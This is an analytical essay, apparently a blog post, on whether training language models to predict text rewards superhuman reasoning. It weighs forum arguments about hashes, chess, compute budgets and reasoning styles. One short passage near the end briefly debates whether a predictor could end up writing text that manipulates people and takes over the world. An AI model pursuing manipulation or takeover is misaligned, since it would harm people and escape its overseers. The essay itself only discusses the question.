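The argument doesn't use the conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*h*). Suppose the best human guesser has a loss of 1.2 bits per character and the best predictor within the budget has a loss of 0.7. Then a predictor that matches the best human can still reduce its loss by half a bit per character by exceeding human ability, whether the entropy of English is 0.6 bits or 0.1.

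The inequality probably holds already. Ren and colleagues' online guessers had an upper bound of 1.41 bits per character, and language models do much better on web pages. The texts and alphabets differ, but the gap is large. The gap may not reflect better reasoning, though. Kulveit calls GPT-4 "width superhuman" because its task is to model the writing of all humanity, which doesn't suit a single human mind. He compares it to Amazon's recommender system, which would beat any person at recommending products to a hundred million customers but would probably lose to someone who had studied one customer's tastes. He thinks humanity as a whole would do significantly better than GPT-4 if each person studied and predicted the writing of one other person.

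A model can therefore have a lower loss than any human just because it has read more. The incentive claim is interesting only if some of the removable loss can be removed only by reasoning better than people can. The chess games meet that condition, though only in one narrow field.

### Which examples survive a budget

The examples that make a perfect predictor sound most impressive stop working within a feasible budget. Suppose a text gives a 256-bit hash and then the message, which is one of 2⁸⁰ equally likely messages. A predictor with unlimited computing can hash every possible message in advance, so it loses 80 bits on the whole text. A predictor with the earlier budget of 10¹⁵ steps per token can't search 2⁸⁰ messages, so it loses 256 bits on the hash, which looks like random coin flips, and another 80 on the message, for a total of 336. Neither a person nor any feasible predictor could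 do better on the hash, so a feasible predictor can't lower its loss on this text through superhuman skill with hashes.

As one commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* notes, this depends on the message being hard to guess. Leaked databases sometimes list hashes next to the passwords that produced them. If a password is one of a million common ones, a program can hash all of them in a few billion steps and compare the results with the listed hash, which nobody could do by hand in a reasonable time. The program's loss is then about 20 bits on the hash and zero on the password.

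Factoring also has an easy version. Cao and Vempala's example, 49990139543, has a prime factor below its square root, about 223,585, and there are about 20,000 primes in that range. Someone who tried one per minute might need two weeks, working nonstop, but a computer needs less than a second.

The table compares several texts under the assumption that the true distribution comes from a random process, not from frequencies in existing text. "Human" means a person with pencil, paper and a few hours.

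| Text to predict | Could a predictor with unlimited computing beat every human? | Could a feasible predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| A message after its hash, from 2⁸⁰ possible messages | Yes | No |
| A password after its hash, from a million common ones | Yes | Yes |
| The smaller prime factor of a 2,048-bit product | Yes | Only on the second half of its digits |
| The prime factors of 49990139543 | Yes | Yes |
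| The next move in a game between chess engines | Yes | Yes |
| Next week's lottery numbers | No | No |
| The result of an experiment, after its method | Probably | Unknown |

The Bayes-optimal predictor and the best computable one hardly differ, so the choice between those two definitions hardly affects the argument. Whether the definition limits the predictor's compute matters much more.

A computing budget also limits the incentive claim. The best predictor within a tiny budget might only count symbols, so it would be perfect by the definition based on limited computing but far less able than a child. Even with a large budget, a feasible ability is worth having only if it saves more bits than any other use of the same computing, which is Kulveit's point about cognitive economy. If developers keep enlarging the budget, though, a larger predictor can do everything a smaller one does and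 also include a chess engine. So the task keeps rewarding feasible superhuman abilities as models grow, but for a model of any fixed size, the reward stops at the lowest loss possible for that size.

### Whether the task is harder than being human

Kulveit accepts the incentive claim but objects to Yudkowsky calling it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a task harder than being an actual human. This looks to him like a type error, because a task has no definite difficulty until someone says how well it has to be done.

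He argues that one thing human brains do is reduce errors in predicting sensory input. Perfectly predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in a retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting internet text, because either could depend on almost anything in the universe. A friend of his who worked on the data behind the paper announcing the detection of the Higgs particle needed a mental model of what huge numbers of particle collisions look like after detectors and computers have processed them.

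Kulveit then considers standards below perfection. Predicting text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting one's senses well enough to function as a typical human, but he finds this comparison uninformative. Predicting text as well as GPT-4 does is hard to rank against functioning as a human, since people and GPT-4 each fail at the other's task. Failing at a task that another system can do also doesn't make someone less intelligent overall. For example, Kulveit can't remember a random 50,000-digit number, though his phone can.

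He also offers readers a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP in the next five minutes. The offer gives them an extremely hard task and a high reward, but it doesn't make them smarter.

One commenter answered that training changes a GPT whenever it predicts badly, while nobody performs brain surgery on a person after every mistake. Kulveit replied that the brain adjusts itself when it mispredicts what it sees. The commenter responded that they had failed to prove P ≠ NP but had predicted their next five minutes of sensory input quite well, because they were sitting in a quiet room. Perfectly predicting sensory input may be as hard as perfectly predicting text, but the prediction tasks that people and GPTs face in practice are very different.

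I think Kulveit is right about the sentence, since "harder" does need a standard of performance. But the incentive claim holds without it. When forum members reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in 2024, a defender argued that Yudkowsky was describing which way the loss slopes for a predictor with roughly human abilities, which would make the lowest point of the loss irrelevant. Kulveit answered that he was disputing only one step of the reasoning and wasn't claiming that the broader argument was wrong.

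Yudkowsky endorsed a similar reading, on which the task is harder than matching human performance at it. The reader who proposed it added that this is true of practically all tasks, including playing chess and calculating the digits of pi. The incentive claim is therefore safe, but little follows from it. Training a system to calculate pi would also reward it for exceeding human ability, and nobody expects that system to become generally intelligent. Predicting text draws on nearly every subject, so it could reward much broader abilities, though a real system might not acquire them.

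### What the forecast adds

The forecast needs the incentive claim and four more premises.

1. Prediction keeps rewarding ability above the human level.
2. A predictor with broad superhuman abilities is possible within the computing that developers can afford.
3. Once a predictor is about as able as people are, the cheapest remaining reductions in loss come from reasoning better than people do.
4. Training on the available text finds such a predictor.
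5. The resulting system uses those abilities in what it writes or does.

The definitions based on the true distribution and on the best program don't supply these premises. A predictor that was perfect in either sense would factor 2,048-bit products, but no feasible system can get close to that. A small average excess loss doesn't guarantee such rare abilities either. Only the definition based on limited computation describes a predictor that engineers could build.

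Even then, the forecast depends on which ways of lowering the loss are easiest. A human-level predictor could store more names and facts or learn the habits of more writers, without reasoning any better. Suppose doubling a model's size lowers its loss by 0.05 bits per token. Perhaps 0.049 of that comes from rarer facts and 0.001 from better reasoning, or perhaps the proportions are reversed. The loss is the same either way, so measuring how much the model's reasoning has improved requires testing its abilities directly.

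jbash, the commenter who raised the RSA example earlier, thinks perfect prediction is irrelevant to real systems. jbash agrees that an approximately perfect predictor would have to be "very smart and smart in a very weird way", but sees no reason to think current architectures can get that good with realistic limits on their size and training data. Even if their progress looks exponential, jbash would bet that it will level off.

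Other commenters replied that Yudkowsky never predicted that perfect predictors would exist, and that he was rebutting people who say a system trained on human text can't become superintelligent. They added that a system doesn't have to reverse hashes to be dangerous, and that models had kept gaining abilities as they grew. jbash answered that anyone who gives a series of extreme examples is assuming these architectures can become very good predictors, and has to make that assumption plausible.

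I find jbash's objection convincing against anyone who infers the forecast from the difficulty of perfect prediction, but it doesn't affect the incentive claim. The point about growing abilities supports the forecast separately, since it extends a trend and involves no ideal predictor. jbash also allowed that models might become dangerous long before they came close to perfection, perhaps by imitation alone, and that developers could add other components when prediction stopped yielding gains.

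In that 2023 discussion, one participant didn't believe that a language model could become superhuman at writing code. In 2026, AGI Friday judged that anyone who cared only about productivity would get more done with a week of access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 than with a full-time junior developer. This is one user's impression, but it supports the people who expected the trend to continue. It is weaker evidence about next-token prediction, because models now also get other kinds of training.

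### What a predictor works out and what it writes

Another objection is that even if training produced a nearly perfect predictor, it wouldn't behave in superhuman ways. Training on web text rewards a model for matching the distribution of that text, which doesn't contain superintelligent behaviour.

Suppose someone gives the predictor the prefix "The solution to the alignment problem is", meaning the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On today's web, sentences that begin this way usually go on to say that nobody has a solution. Even a predictor that could derive the solution would correctly give it almost no probability, because the people who write such sentences don't know it.

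Prompting doesn't easily avoid this problem. A prompt might say that the year is 2050 and that the following is a textbook on how researchers solved alignment. But on the current web, such a passage probably comes from a discussion of prompting or a very strange forum, and the ideal predictor would continue it accordingly. Training a model to answer questions changes the distribution it has to match, but people who answer questions about alignment also say that the problem is open.

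Better prediction could even make this worse. Children learning English often say "goed" before they learn the exception. Similarly, a mediocre predictor might generalise beyond its data and give an answer that nobody would have written, and more training would correct it.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the documents the process could produce with this opening contains the real solution. A predictor that matched the true distribution would write the solution about once in 10,000 attempts. To find it, a reader would need a test that picks out one answer in 10,000, or about 13 bits of selection. A program could do that for a formal mathematical proof, but nobody has a comparable test for a solution to alignment.

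If no document ever contained the solution, training wouldn't reward working it out unless doing so helped to predict something else. This limits the incentive claim too, because training rewards an ability only if it helps to predict something that somebody writes down.

In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, titotal raises a related objection about a future GPT trained only on chess games between humans, with no engine games and no cheating. It would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, but it would be learning to play like a human, and titotal expects that the chess engine Stockfish would still crush it.

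Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess after the words "This is a game which white wins". Suppose that in some position, White plays one move 70% of the time and wins 40% of those games, and plays a better move 30% of the time and wins 60% of those. By Bayes' rule, knowing that White wins raises the better move's probability from 30% to 0.18/0.46, or 39%. That helps, but the predictor would still be far from always finding the best move. It would also predict that Black makes the kinds of mistakes that lose games, which Stockfish wouldn't make.

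So I doubt that naming the winner would be enough for superhuman play, though many small improvements over a game could add up to a lot. Shlomi also said that a good enough predictor of texts that list the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs could solve NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check. He didn't expect GPT-9 to do this, but he blamed architectures and training processes, not the loss function. titotal replied that the loss function is a limitation once efficiency counts. Shlomi was considering what the loss rewards in a predictor with unlimited computing, while titotal was asking what a system gets from the computing it uses.

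How people use the probabilities also affects how able the system looks. Maia is a family of neural networks, each trained on the games of human chess players at a given rating. The weaker versions apparently play much better than the people they learned from, probably because each player makes different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's move. A program that always plays the most probable move leaves out many of those mistakes, even though the predictor has given them the right probabilities.

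jbash applied the same distinction to danger. Text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, jbash argued, because no source in the training data produces such text. A commenter replied that this assumes the trained system ends up pursuing the goal its developers trained it for. jbash had claimed only that a problem wasn't obvious, and answered that the developers' goal isn't guaranteed to fail either.

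### Text as a record of the world

Much of web text records how the world behaves, whereas the argument that it contains no superintelligent behaviour is about the people who wrote it. Kulveit suggests thinking of text as a GPT's sensory input, which the entire universe generates, just as it generates a person's.

The earlier example of the doctors' notes on a bat farmer relies on this. A predictor with a theory of the disease writes what it has worked out, so if it reads that a bat farmer has a cough and it expects a fever, it writes "fever". Someone who wanted its forecast for a new patient could give it an unfinished case history. Getting the theory itself would be harder, because none of the doctors wrote one down.

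However, a predictor can often do well without a theory. Suppose 90% of bat farmers with a cough develop a fever, but a predictor that relies on the general association between coughs and fevers assigns fever a probability of 60%. Predicting 90% instead would reduce its average loss by about a third of a bit per patient, but it can learn that figure by counting a few dozen cases.

Counting stops working when patients differ in many ways. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are about a million combinations, and a thousand case histories cover only a tiny fraction of them. To predict new patients well, the predictor needs a compact rule that connects the facts, which is closer to a theory. AGI Friday expects a network to build such a rule at some point as its predictions improve.

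Building such a theory would make the predictor more able than the doctors who wrote the notes, so the example refutes the idea that a predictor can't understand more than the people who wrote its text. But the predictor wouldn't necessarily be more able than every human, since an epidemiologist with the same thousand notes might find the same rule. To reach a superhuman level, it would have to find rules that no person could find in those notes, and the example gives no reason to think that finding them would be the easiest way to save bits.

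The predictor is also limited by what the notes record. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* uses Plato's image of people in a cave who know the outside world only by its shadows on the wall. It puts a GPT trained on text in a second cave, where it can learn about the world only by listening to the people in the first. If the doctors never recorded which patients had handled live bats, even an ideal predictor could only guess this from other details.

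AGI Friday also reports a test of whether models have moved from association to working things out. An old Llama model answered 3, half of six, when asked how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut. Newer models get it right. A single question can't establish much, and the newer models have also had more kinds of training, so the improvement may not come from better next-token prediction.

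### Reasoning in order to predict people, or by predicting them

Christiano agrees that GPTs are predictors and that they would become much smarter than humans in the limit. He also asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say or by predicting what a person would say, a question the loss function doesn't settle.

Christiano suggested asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and also to predict the words of a person thinking through the outcome step by step. If the step-by-step version gives better answers, an important part of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that work for people. He expected each approach to be better in some ways. Models have absorbed a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, which helps with direct prediction. But he thought imitating human steps was the most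 useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks.

The comparison is hard to interpret because a model that writes out steps also does more computing before it answers. A fair test would give direct prediction the same amount of extra computing.

The answer matters for the forecast because text contains many worked demonstrations, such as proofs, textbook solutions and arguments, up to the human level but few above it. Up to that level, copying the demonstrations may be the easiest way to reduce loss. Above it, the predictor has to learn mostly from outcomes, such as an engine's moves or a patient's fever. A model that got most of its ability by copying human steps might therefore improve more slowly once it reached the human level, although it could still gain from combining many people's methods. A model that had worked out its own methods in order to predict would be less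 likely to slow down there.

Kulveit expected that GPT-4 had learned clever algorithms partly because they helped it predict people and partly by picking them up from human text, but he wasn't sure of the proportions. Christiano thinks that close to the limit a model would gain almost nothing by following human steps. But he expects AI to transform the world well before then, so the question will stay empirical for the period that matters.

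The training objective doesn't determine how a model reasons. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares next-token prediction to evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing a maths problem aren't thinking about either. He also describes Anthropic's research into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helices in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the helices to compare the quantities.

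Nobody could have copied that method from a web page, so it is a small, clear example of a model developing its own technique to predict text. It also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that GPTs won't think the way humans do. But people can easily see where a line is about to end, so an unfamiliar method isn't necessarily superhuman. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a successful answer whether or not a person would have written it, so the forecast of superhuman intelligence no longer depends on prediction alone.
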